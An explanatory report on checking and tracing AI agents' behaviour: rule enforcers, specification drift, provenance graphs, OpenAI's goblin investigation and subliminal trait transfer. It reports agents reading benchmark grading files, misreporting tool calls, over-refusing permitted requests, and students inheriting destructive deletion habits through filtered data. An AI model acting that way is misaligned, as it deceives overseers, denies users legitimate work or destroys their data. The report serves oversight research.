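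For rules that forbid something, Xiao and colleagues prove that the live check and a later check of the finished trace agree, provided the assumption held. A rule that requires something, such as a confirmation email at some point after each refund, can't be judged broken until the session ends, because the agent might still send the email. Agreement between the two checks doesn't ensure that the rules are the right ones.

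According to *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026), if an agent departs from its contract at a rate $\alpha$ and corrections pull it back at a higher rate $\gamma$, the expected departure stays within $\alpha/\gamma$. This guarantee holds only if agents drift in the way the mathematical model assumes. In tests covering 1,980 sessions, agents with contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 minor violations per session that agents without contracts missed. That comparison is weak evidence, because an agent without a contract has no rules to check its behaviour against.

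ContrAgent's results are more informative because they include the rules' drawbacks. Xiao and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash in four setups on SOPBench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests in seven fields, such as banking and healthcare, and company policy forbids some of the requests.

| Setup | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Permitted tasks completed, ten or more rules | Forbidden tasks blocked, ten or more rules |
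|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 91% | 32% | 100% | 0% |
| Policy in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 18% | 84% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 6% | 96% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

With the policy in its prompt, the agent refused many requests that the policy allowed, and it did so much more often as the policy grew. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker model, the prompted agent blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks. ContrAgent still blocked 98%, although the weaker agent completed only 68% of the permitted tasks.

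SOPBench's policies are structured and convert easily into formulas, but a real shop's refund policy would be messier. Even on SOPBench, the contracts caught only about 75% of 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had broken the policy. Supplying perfect information for the most influential test raised this by only 0.3 percentage points, so Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to gaps in the contracts.

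*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses a simpler format, in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. One rule runs before any bank transfer and makes the agent ask the user if the recipient is not a verified family member. Another stops a household robot from pouring water onto anything not on a list of objects that may get wet. With rules like these, the robot carried out none of the hazardous instructions in ten categories, compared with 79% in the worst category without them. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

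### Passing the tests without the instructions

Developers often give agents instructions as a skill, a folder of guidance, reference documents and helper scripts that the agent can open when needed. *VIGIL* (2026) treats the skill's documents as the specification and identifies the tool call that violated it. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a skill agents use.

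Their software runs outside the agent, at the level of the operating system, and logs the programs, files and network addresses used by the agent and any script it starts. From this log they compute skill coverage, the share of the skill's files that the agent reads, changes or runs. They also compute how similar repeated runs of a task are. Two runs score 1 if they use the same resources in the same proportions, and 0 if they share none.

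Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times each with three models released in the summer of 2026. All three runs passed every test for 88 combinations of task and model. In 15 of the 88 (17%), at least one run reached the answer without the skill's guidance, usually because the agent left some or all of the files unopened. In 16 (18%), the agent did something unrelated to the task, such as contacting an irrelevant website. In six of those 16, it read the benchmark's grading files.

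One task asked the agent to find invented references in a bibliography. The skill had 14 files and required the agent to look up each reference's DOI, a permanent identifier for publications, and to search Google Scholar and PubMed. Three runs with the model GLM-5.3 Flash used one, one and two of the files. The first two runs were fairly similar in the programs they used (a similarity of 0.67), but the third scored only 0.36 against either of them. All three runs passed all nine tests, although none of the required lookups succeeded in the third. In that run, the agent concluded that three references were fake because their DOIs looked odd and a search for their titles found no exact match. It was right, but the same method could easily miss a fake reference with a plausible DOI.

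Low coverage doesn't have to mean the model was careless or disobedient, because a missing program or a truncated document can produce the same low score. A task may also need only one document out of 14, and an agent can open a file without following it. In that third run, the agent did try the skill's Google Scholar script, which failed because software it needed was missing. Earlier, the agent had printed the skill's instructions and the bibliography with a single command, and the output was truncated, so some of the instructions may not have reached the model at that point.

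Similarity between runs is also normally well below 1. Three runs of the same task with GPT-5.6 Terra had an average similarity of 0.60, and adding runs of a very different task lowered the average to 0.30.

### When the specification is at fault

An agent can also follow its instructions and still do the wrong thing, if they are not the instructions its developers intended. Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, describe this happening to their own research assistant. It searched an archive of about 6,900 documents through six personas, each with instructions about what to look for. For example, one traced who had worked with whom, and another looked for evidence and methods.

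After the system moved to a new development environment, three of its six personas were gone. An AI assistant in the new environment had apparently written three replacements that nobody had specified. Several paired ethnically coded names with stereotyped roles, such as an East Asian name for a critic of technology. This happened before any user had talked to the system. The new personas could have passed a check against their own instructions, so Brennan and Cheong conclude that somebody must also verify that the deployed specification matches the intended one.

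This check is easy to automate, because software can compare two texts character by character. Amazon Web Services' guidance page *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* recommends storing approved prompts and guardrail settings under version control, regularly comparing them across environments and raising an alert for any unexplained difference. Brennan and Cheong expect that measuring behaviour would also reveal a swap, but that may be less dependable. In another of their tests, a sceptical character and an earnest one running on the same model sounded quite different but gave nearly the same core advice. They ran each question only once, so this is weak evidence at most.

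A correct rule can also apply in too few places. Microsoft describes an agent with a well-tested authorisation check for deposit accounts. The services for loans, brokerage and client records came later and never called that check. Microsoft's testing tool found the gap by generating cases from the general requirement and running them through the agent.

Even a specification that applies everywhere may contain conflicts and gaps. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for them in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave. They had language models write more than 300,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph telling the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve models from four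 companies answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each value. The researchers used the spread of the scores to measure how much the models disagreed.

Three models then judged, by majority vote, whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. All five failed in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of those where they disagreed strongly. If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies them. Zhang and colleagues read such cases and found rules that directly contradicted each other. When a request had both dangerous and legitimate uses, refusing it broke the rule to assume good intentions, while answering it broke the safety rules.

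They also found gaps in the Model Spec. When a user asked how to build self-defence tools at home, all the OpenAI models refused, and every refusal complied with the Model Spec. Some models suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered no alternatives, but the Model Spec gave no grounds for preferring the more helpful refusals.

The judges disagreed about what the rules meant, and any two gave the same verdict only 68% to 77% of the time. For example, one user wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted the answer because it contained no false statements, while Claude Sonnet 4 considered the omission a breach of the rule on accuracy. The measured failure rate depends heavily on these interpretations. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one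 judge's objection was enough.

Zhang and colleagues wrote the scenarios to provoke conflicts, so these percentages don't measure how often ordinary users run into one. The models also answered questions without taking any actions. Still, the study shows that even a long, careful document can leave its readers unsure what it requires, and a shop's refund policy has probably been checked less closely.

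Adding clauses to the prompt has a drawback too, but a change of model version is more likely to reduce compliance with requirements the prompt leaves out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, including travel advice and product descriptions, and left some of them out of each prompt. In 41% of cases, the models still met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. When the model version changed, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. After one update to GPT-4o, answers were 48% less likely to be easy to skim if the prompt didn't ask for that.

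But stating every requirement lowered accuracy by as much as 19%, because the models struggled to follow so many instructions at once. Yang and colleagues got better results by stating only the requirements that a model did not already meet. A shop could do the same, as long as it keeps the complete list elsewhere and checks every requirement on it whenever the model changes.

### A broken rule is still a symptom

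Critics of this approach can point out that a broken rule is only a symptom. Xiao and colleagues also checked recorded runs of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. On its telecom tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage in 46% of its successful runs, although the policy required the lookup first. The checker shows which rule the agent broke and at which step, but not whether the cause was its training, a vague tool description or a rule that is easy to miss in a long prompt. Each of these needs a different repair. ContrAgent can prevent the harm by blocking the action, but that doesn't fix the cause.

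Some breaches also matter little. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), which presents a tool for extracting rules from system prompts and checking traces against them, reports agents that skipped a calculator they had been told to use. In the runs that Xiao and colleagues checked, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke the policies' rule against messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn in 97% to 99% of its successful runs. The share of tasks that the model completed four times out of four without a violation was zero with that rule included and, in the three fields tested, 59%, 26% and 19% with it left out. Unless the rule protects customers in some way, the shop should probably delete it.

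Much behaviour falls under no rule. AgentSpy's security rules, for example, caught 14 of 18 attacks that agents had carried out. The other four all came from a script that added an attacker's address to the settings of Git, a version-control program. The change stayed inside the agent's permitted workspace, so it broke no rule. An agent can also get worse by obeying its instructions, as Claude Code did when Anthropic limited the length of its messages.

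Defenders can answer part of this objection by listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. A robot that may pour water only onto listed objects is also safe with objects that nobody thought of, though it will refuse some harmless requests. For everything else, Song proposes grouping the runs that match no known situation, so that a cluster of unfamiliar requests leads to a new rule. The shop still learns of the gap only after customers have found it. A fluent but wrong answer to a familiar request may not stand out, so complaints and outcome checks are still needed to catch such cases.

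The objection that a broken rule is only a symptom is strongest when the agent ignored a clear rule. If the refund cap was missing, ambiguous, in conflict with another rule or absent from the live prompt, fixing that fault should end the overpayments, and the shop can do it the same day. If the model received a clear cap and still paid $140, the shop can enforce the cap outside the model while it looks for the reason. To tell whether the model ignored the cap or never received it, the investigator needs a record of the prompt the model received that day, which the specification doesn't contain.

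## The case for recording where behaviour comes from

People who want companies to record the provenance of an agent's behaviour have two kinds in mind. Execution provenance covers one run of the agent, including the prompt and other inputs, software versions, tool results and earlier steps that led it to refund $140 for two chairs. Training provenance covers the data and rewards that gave the model a disposition, such as a readiness to pay whatever a customer asks, before the shop used it. The shop can record most of its agent's execution provenance, but the model's vendor normally holds the training provenance.

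### One wrong refund as a graph

The W3C standard for provenance, PROV, supplies a vocabulary for such records. Its data model, *Prov-dm*, has three basic elements. An entity is a thing, such as a prompt file, an order record or a payment. An activity, such as a call to the model, takes place over time and acts on entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. PROV's "agent" therefore covers much more than AI agents, including engineers.

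Relations join these elements into a graph. They include "used", "was generated by", "was derived from" and "was associated with", according to the documentation of prov, a programming library for the standard. Dublin Core, an organisation that maintains vocabularies for describing documents, adds attribution and delegation.

Suppose the shop's engineers add the $100 cap on Monday, in version 12 of the system prompt. On Tuesday the agent pays $140 for the chairs. A small graph of that refund could contain these relations:

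| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Payment of $140 | was generated by | Call to the payment tool |
| Call to the payment tool | used | Payment request for $140 |
| Payment request for $140 | was generated by | Third model call |
| Third model call | used | Order record |
| Third model call | used | System prompt, version 11 |
| Third model call | was associated with | Refund agent |
| System prompt, version 12 | was derived from | System prompt, version 11 |
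| System prompt, version 12 | was attributed to | Engineer who added the cap |

Each relation links a result to its origin, so an investigator starts at the payment and works backwards. The payment came from the payment request, which came from the third model call. That call used version 11 of the prompt, which has no cap. Version 12 has the cap, but no model call used it, so the cap never reached the live system.

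The graph is less helpful about the order record. The software passed the record to the model, so the model call "used" it in PROV's sense, but the agent might have requested $140 only because the customer asked for that amount.

### Use, dependence and support

This difference between using something and depending on it is central to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do and the evidence they act on. The survey extends PROV's vocabulary to nine relations and sorts them by what it takes to establish each one.

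Ordinary logs can show that a model call used the order record, because the harness put the record into the call. No log, however detailed, can show that the refund depended on the record, meaning that the agent would have acted differently without it. To establish that, an investigator has to repeat the step with the record removed or altered, or track the flow of information through the system while it runs. To decide whether a policy passage supports the refund, somebody has to read both and judge whether the passage justifies the payment.

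An agent's action can depend on information that does not support it. For example, a false note in the agent's memory that a customer has no refund limit can cause a payment without justifying it. A policy passage can also support a payment that the agent would have made anyway.

Wang and colleagues also want every relation labelled by origin, as logged by the software, inferred later by a person or model, or declared by the agent. They consider the agent's declarations the weakest of the three, since a model can cite a passage it did not use or act on a memory it never mentions.

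Wang and colleagues therefore advise companies that want to explain their agents' actions to keep logging at the level of steps, and to spend money instead on the ability to replay runs and on a procedure for human annotators. Finer logs, even down to single tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes), yield no new information about dependence or support.

Replaying also takes many model calls. Suppose the refund took 12 calls, each with five inputs that might have mattered, which makes 60 possible dependences. Because the model's output varies from run to run, the investigator might repeat each call ten times unchanged and ten times with each input removed. That comes to $12 \times 10 + 60 \times 10 = 720$ model calls for a single refund. A shop would do this for a payment that led to a lawsuit, but otherwise would test only the two or three inputs that look suspicious.

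### Which measures exist

The survey separates measures that researchers already use from those that they have only proposed.

| What the measure concerns | Examples | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Whether sources support an agent's claims | Share of citations that support the claim | Established |
| Whether unsafe content influences actions | Attack success rate, policy violation rate | Established |
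| Whether traces help people find and repair failures | Accuracy in locating the failure, success of the repair | Established in part, for locating failures |
| Whether the record of a run is complete and correct | Trace completeness, dependency coverage, temporal consistency, provenance accuracy | Proposed |

The last row matters most to anyone who wants to rely on provenance, but it is the only one with no working measures. Trace completeness would be the share of events and relations in a run that the trace contains. It is hard to measure because missing events leave no record, so researchers would have to build a reference harness that logs everything and compare other systems with it. Dependency coverage would be the share of real dependences that a system finds, which researchers could check by replay. Temporal consistency would count contradictions within the record, such as a refund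 issued under a policy the shop had already withdrawn. It needs no outside reference, so it looks like the easiest to start with.

A deeper problem with provenance accuracy, the share of recorded relations that are correct, is that several graphs of the same run may be defensible. For example, the $140 may have appeared both in the customer's message and in the order record. Removing either one alone leaves the refund unchanged, so neither was necessary, yet the agent got the number from at least one of them. Wang and colleagues describe three ways to score such cases but don't choose among them. A benchmark could accept any graph from an agreed set, score each relation by how many annotators marked it, or compare the system's graph with the smallest one that still explains the outputs. The last option would lose information whenever two inputs were each sufficient on their own.

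None of the 25 benchmark entries in the catalogue covers the whole chain from evidence to repair. This finding applies only to the works collected by starting from 15 chosen papers and following citations, and no second person independently checked the classifications.

They also found no system whose published description shows that its traces are protected against later alteration. A shop that debugs its own agent can accept this, but a customer who disputes a refund would have to trust a record that the shop could have edited. A cryptographic signature would help detect deletions and changes, but it would not correct a mistaken relation.

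### The agent's account and the intercepted calls

Tool calls don't show why the agent made them. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, give the example of two agents that investigate the same database failure and make identical tool calls. Both check the listener, the program that accepts connections to the database, but one does so because it is working through every layer of the system in order, and the other because it recognised a code in the error message.

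Vispute and Kadam of Oracle propose an Agent Execution Record in which the agent fills in three fields at every step: what it intends, what it observed and what it infers. The record also includes each version of the agent's plan and a final verdict, with a confidence score and the steps that support it. In their main example, an agent rules out a fault in the network's address lookup, finds the listener down on one of three machines, abandons its original plan and concludes that the machine ran out of memory. The record links the change of plan to the step that prompted it and keeps the rejected explanations.

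These fields contain what the agent reports about its reasoning, and a model can make up a plausible explanation after the fact. Vispute and Kadam therefore add three interceptors that the agent cannot switch off. A wrapper around each tool server logs every request and reply, a trap in the command shell logs every command before it runs, and a watcher logs changes to files. The agent can read these logs but can't alter them.

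After the session, a script compares the two accounts. The agent left out any call that appears only in the interceptors' logs and made up any call that appears only in its own record. The script also compares tool names and inputs. In Vispute and Kadam's example, it would catch an agent that reported a search in the Montreal region when it had sent a request for Ashburn. The result is a fidelity score between 0 and 1. Vispute and Kadam list the score's components, such as the rate of fabricated calls, but give no formula for combining them.

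A high score shows that the agent made the calls it reported, but not that it acted for the reasons it gave. If the refund agent writes "checked the policy" but never opened it, the script will detect the mismatch. If it did open the policy and writes that it paid $140 because the cap applies to each chair separately, nobody can tell from the logs whether that reading led to the payment. Vispute and Kadam accept this limit and compare the fields to a doctor's case notes, which are also self-reported but still useful.

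The design also includes a replay that touches no live system. The software gives a new model or prompt the stored results of the old tool calls and compares its conclusions with the original ones. The shop could replay Tuesday's refund with version 12 of the prompt to see whether the cap holds, without moving any money. This works as long as the new version makes the same calls. If it requests a delivery photo that the old version never requested, the software has no stored result to return.

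The design is still almost entirely untested. Vispute and Kadam report a preliminary deployment on an agent that diagnoses outages, but no fidelity scores from it. The only comparison they make is of estimated storage. An idealised ten-step investigation would take 25 to 130 kilobytes, against about 560 for a common method that saves the agent's full state at each step. They plan to replay 50 incidents under a different prompt, have experts rate the stated intentions in 50 sampled steps, and check whether the agent's confidence predicts when experts agree with it. It is also unclear how much the recording changes the agent's behaviour, because the prompt has to ask for the extra fields. They expect that asking for these fields often improves answers. A team that adopts the design should run its tests with the recording switched on.

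### Fingerprints of software and of behaviour

A list of versions is useful only if it matches what is running. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) worry that somebody could register an approved model and then quietly run another. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, they propose four layers of identity for automated trading agents, two of which concern provenance and behaviour.

The algorithmic fingerprint is static and includes the architecture, a version tag, a snapshot of the configuration and a hash of the model's weights. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice it changes whenever the file does. The behavioural fingerprint is a set of measurements taken over a period such as 30 days, including response time, refusal rate and benchmark scores. The other two layers are a cryptographic key that identifies the agent and a signed statement of what its human owner allows it to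 do.

The static fingerprint cannot expose a swap by itself. The operator registers the hash once and keeps the weights private, so the registered hash stays the same whichever model is running. Ramil and colleagues therefore compare behaviour with a baseline and raise an alarm if, for at least one measure $a$,

$$|m_a - b_a| > \tau_a$$

where $m_a$ is the measured value over the chosen period, $b_a$ the baseline and $\tau_a$ the tolerance. In their invented example, response time has a baseline of 200 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 15, and the tolerance is three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. A measured 280 sets off the alarm. A measured 230 does not.

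They prove that the check detects any swap that moves a monitored measure beyond its tolerance. This follows almost directly from the definition of the alarm, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how many real swaps would move a measure that far. Watching more measures or narrowing the tolerances would catch more swaps but would also cause more false alarms, as with the shop's 40 alarms.

Ramil and colleagues ran no experiment. They acknowledge that a slow network can trigger the alarm and that an adversary can choose a substitute that behaves similarly enough to avoid triggering it. A short measurement period gives noisy results, while a long one delays the alarm.

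The pairing might be more useful to an ordinary company than to a trader looking for fraud. The refund shop can't hash its vendor's weights, but it can hash its own prompts, tool definitions and harness. If the agent's behaviour changes on the day one of those hashes changes, the investigator can start with that component. If behaviour changes while every hash stays the same, the likely causes are things the shop doesn't control, such as the model behind an alias, the vendor's servers or the mix of customers.

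### The goblin investigation

OpenAI could examine everything that its customers can't, and its account of the goblins shows what an investigator can do with training records. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't look alarming, and OpenAI did not yet find a cause.

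The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI broke the mentions down by setting and found them concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The personality's system prompt told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, so the prompt could have been the whole explanation. OpenAI looked further because mentions of goblins had increased from one model release to the next. During reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which scores reward some outputs over others, the model had produced many answers to the same tasks. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers that did not. The reward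 meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It tended to score answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined, though this percentage doesn't show how much higher.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, though from a much lower starting point without it. OpenAI describes a loop that could have spread the habit further, in which the reward favoured a playful style, some playful answers contained goblins, and developers then reused model-written answers as examples in later training. A search of the example answers used to train GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, and some mentions of frogs that were mostly legitimate.

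OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking then fell. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI added an instruction to GPT-5.5's Codex prompt to suppress these mentions.

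The added instruction suppresses the habit in Codex without removing it from the model. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblins back. A company that builds its own product on GPT-5.5 with its own prompt would presumably still see the habit. Removing the reward addresses the cause, but it doesn't change a model that has already learned from that reward. It might not be enough for the next model either if the example answers still contained goblins, which is a good reason to filter those as well.

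The evidence that the reward was the cause is strong but circumstantial. OpenAI did not report training the same model with and without the reward, and it says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. It also gave no figures for a model trained entirely after the repairs. Even if such a model were free of goblins, there would be some doubt about which repair had worked, because OpenAI changed the reward and the data together.

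### Traits that leave no visible mark

OpenAI could find the goblins in its training data by searching for the word, but such a search would miss the traits studied in experiments on "subliminal learning". Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues released these experiments in 2025 and published them in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, according to Hughes's news report *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*.

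*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the basic subliminal learning experiment. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and separators. A "student" model, which never sees the instruction about cats, trains on the remaining lists and becomes more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. Someone reading the lists would find nothing about cats, but a record that they came from a teacher told to love cats would at least give that reader a reason to test the student for the same preference.

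*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) extends the experiment to agents. Distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger or better one, is a common way to make agents cheaper. The researchers trained a teacher on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right answer, such as removing a spam account. The teacher then carried out 400 harmless tasks, such as reading files and writing reports. Dang and colleagues discarded every trajectory that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 word patterns, including forms of "delete", "purge" and "wipe", and trained the student on the rest.

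The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with an account that had broken the terms of service. The same model without the extra training did so in 1.2%. The student's figure is an average over three training runs, which ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%. In a simulated environment where the tool calls took effect, the student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of sessions, compared with 6.4% for the model without the extra training.

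Distillation by itself accounted for part of the rise when the agent had to commit to an action at once. Dang and colleagues found this by comparison with the student of a control teacher, which they trained on the same tasks but with reversible actions in place of the destructive ones. When agents could look things up first, the part due to distillation vanished, but the part specific to the deletion-prone teacher remained.

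The filter may also have left a trace in the data. Of the 400 trajectories from each teacher, it kept only 64, 127 and 245 for the three deletion-prone teachers, and at least 397 for each control. Dang and colleagues point out that an auditor who reads trajectories one at a time can miss a signal that the filter has created across the whole collection. With a provenance record that included the number of discarded trajectories, the auditor would have had a clear warning, because a filter for destructive words shouldn't remove more than half of a teacher's trajectories on harmless tasks, as it did for two of the three.

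Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning is a dependable route for traits. They trace it to LoRA, a cheap form of further training that freezes the model's original weights $W_0$ and learns a small addition:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are narrow, the rank $r$ sets how much they can express, and $\alpha$ scales the addition. In the models tested, the trait passed best at intermediate ranks. In one model, the effect peaked at rank 8 for a preference for cats and rank 64 for eagles. It faded at very low and very high ranks and disappeared when all the weights were trained. A preference for dolphins never passed, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

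Whether the trait appeared also depended on the prompt. One student model was trained on number lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves, with a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. It named wolves in 97.9% of answers under the same prompt, but in 0.9% under a prompt that called it Qwen, its real name. The untrained model named wolves in 8.9%. Nief and colleagues conclude that this channel for passing on traits is fragile. But a tester who tried only the Qwen prompt would have concluded that the student did not have the trait.

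It is unclear how widely their explanation applies. The original experiments found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which researchers can train further only through OpenAI's own service. OpenAI doesn't disclose the method that service uses, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether LoRA is responsible there. Dang and colleagues used LoRA for all their models, so their result might not hold under full training either. Judging the risk in a particular model therefore requires a record of how it was trained, including the rank and the prompt, and of where the data came from.

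### What came before and what caused it

The main objection to provenance is that it records what preceded an action, which may not be what caused it. Before the $140 payment, the agent read the customer's message, the order record and a prompt without a cap, but it may have ignored two of them. A graph with hundreds of relations can make an investigator feel well informed without ruling out any possible cause. Even with a full trace, identifying the step that caused a failure is error-prone.

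Defenders can reply that a proper test depends on the record. To find out whether the missing cap mattered, an investigator can rerun the third model call several times each with versions 11 and 12 of the prompt, but only if the shop kept both prompts and the order record. This argument holds for execution but is weaker for training, where the equivalent test means retraining a large model without the suspect reward. Developers can run a smaller test by giving two copies of a model different extra training, as the subliminal-learning researchers did, but the result may not carry over to the full model.

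A further objection is that a record of origin helps only those who already know that the origin is bad. The researchers knew that their teacher models favoured cats or deleted files because they had made them that way. A developer who reads "generated by model X" learns nothing unless somebody has noticed the trait in X. Once somebody has, the record shows which later models learned from X and need testing. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's training examples after its staff and users had noticed the goblins, and the training records helped to explain the behaviour.

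Most companies that use a model can't see how it was trained. The shop has no access to the vendor's rewards or example answers, and even OpenAI's unusually open account is a narrative with selected figures. The shop still gets some of the benefit when the vendor keeps good records, because the vendor can then repair a fault at its origin for every customer. The shop can also narrow down the cause without those records by replaying stored requests on the old and new model versions, with everything else held fixed. If only the new version overpays, the model change matters, and the shop can go back to the old version if the vendor still offers it.

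The objection is weakest for companies that distil their own agents. They choose the teacher, write its instructions, set the filter and run the training, so they can record all of it. If the refund shop trained a small model on a larger model's conversations with customers, it would have the records of its own agent's training, except for the training that vendors had already done on both models. Who else may see these records, and on what terms, is a question for contracts and regulators.

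Provenance also doesn't show whether a refund was correct. The graph of a correct $40 payment has the same shape as the graph of a wrong one, so somebody still needs a specification, a complaint or a check of the accounts to tell them apart. The cause of a fall in the success rate can also be hard to identify. If the shop rewrote its prompt and its vendor updated the model in the same month, both changes will appear in the graphs of failed and successful refunds, making it hard to tell which change caused the fall.

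## Why a falling score does not identify its cause

People who favour monitoring, specifications or provenance disagree about how much a company can learn from a score alone. Suppose the refund agent completes 90% of requests in March and 81% in April, and the shop handles too many requests for chance to explain the drop. At least four explanations fit these numbers.

- General decline: the agent has become a tenth less likely to succeed at every request, perhaps after a change of model, and $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$.
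- A broken fifth: in one fifth of sessions the success rate has dropped from 90% to 45%, perhaps because they run on a faulty server, and the other sessions go as well as before. This gives $0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.45 = 0.81$.
- A harder mix: the agent still completes 95% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones, but hard requests have grown from 14% of traffic to 40%. The April figure is then $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.60 = 0.81$.
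- A stricter judge: the agent and its customers are the same as in March, but a new judge wrongly fails a tenth of the good runs, and again $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$.

Each explanation calls for a different repair. The shop might go back to the old model, replace the server, send hard requests to its staff, or leave the agent alone and restore the old judge.

A first step is to look at easy and hard requests separately. The table assumes that the faulty server gets the usual mix of the two, and that the new judge is equally biased on both.

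| Explanation | Easy requests in April | Hard requests in April | March runs, graded again by the April judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| General decline | 85.5% | 54% | 90% |
| Broken fifth | 85.5% | 54% | 90% |
| Harder mix | 95% | 60% | 90% |
| Stricter judge | 85.5% | 54% | 81% |

This split is enough to identify the harder mix, because only that explanation leaves both success rates where they were in March. The other three explanations produce the same figures as one another.

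The shop can test the judge by having it grade old runs again. If the old judge passed 180 of 200 stored runs from March, the stricter one will pass only about 162 of them. Neither the agent nor its customers could have caused that drop, because the runs are the same. The test takes 200 calls to the judge and no new agent runs, but the shop must have kept the March traces.

To distinguish a general decline from a fault affecting a fifth of sessions, the shop needs a record of what the affected sessions have in common. If it logged which server handled each session, it would find a success rate of 45% on one server and 90% on the rest. Without that log, repeating the same requests wouldn't help, because when sessions are assigned to servers at random, an easy request succeeds 85.5% of the time and a hard one 54% under either explanation.

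### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Researchers can disagree about what a fall means even when they know where the change happened. OpenAI kept dated copies of its models, so Chen, Zaharia and Zou could ask the March and June 2023 copies of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same 500 questions, each about whether a number, such as 17,077, was prime. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (July 2023) reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The prompt told the models to reason step by step, but GPT-4's average answer shrank from 821 characters to about four. Chen and colleagues suggested that the June version had stopped following that instruction.

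Many users already believed that GPT-4 had got worse, and the paper seemed to confirm it. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the paper's test were prime, so a model that always said yes would have scored 100%. They tested the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30 so that no small factor would give the answer away. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed prime, and the June version almost always guessed composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. Even when the models wrote out their reasoning, they mostly listed the possible factors without trying them.

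A model that answers "prime" 97.6% of the time, regardless of the number, scores 97.6% on primes, 2.4% on composites, and 50% on an equal mixture of the two. A model that answers "prime" only 2.4% of the time scores 2.4% on primes but still 50% on the mixture. A 95-point fall on primes can therefore occur without any loss of skill.

In a coding test, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, apparently because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test did not check whether the code inside the marks was correct.

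They concluded that the models' behaviour had changed but that nothing in the paper showed a loss of capability. They still took the change seriously, because it could have broken software that ran GPT-4's answers directly. An alarm in June 2023 would have been justified, but it would have been wrong to conclude that GPT-4 had got worse at mathematics.

### A new reviewer and a flat score

The opposite mistake is to miss a real change. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied Zara, a voice-and-video agent that interviews job applicants for the recruitment company micro1. The study isn't independent, since Esposito is micro1's chief economist, according to the company's *Decoding the Economics of AI* (2026).

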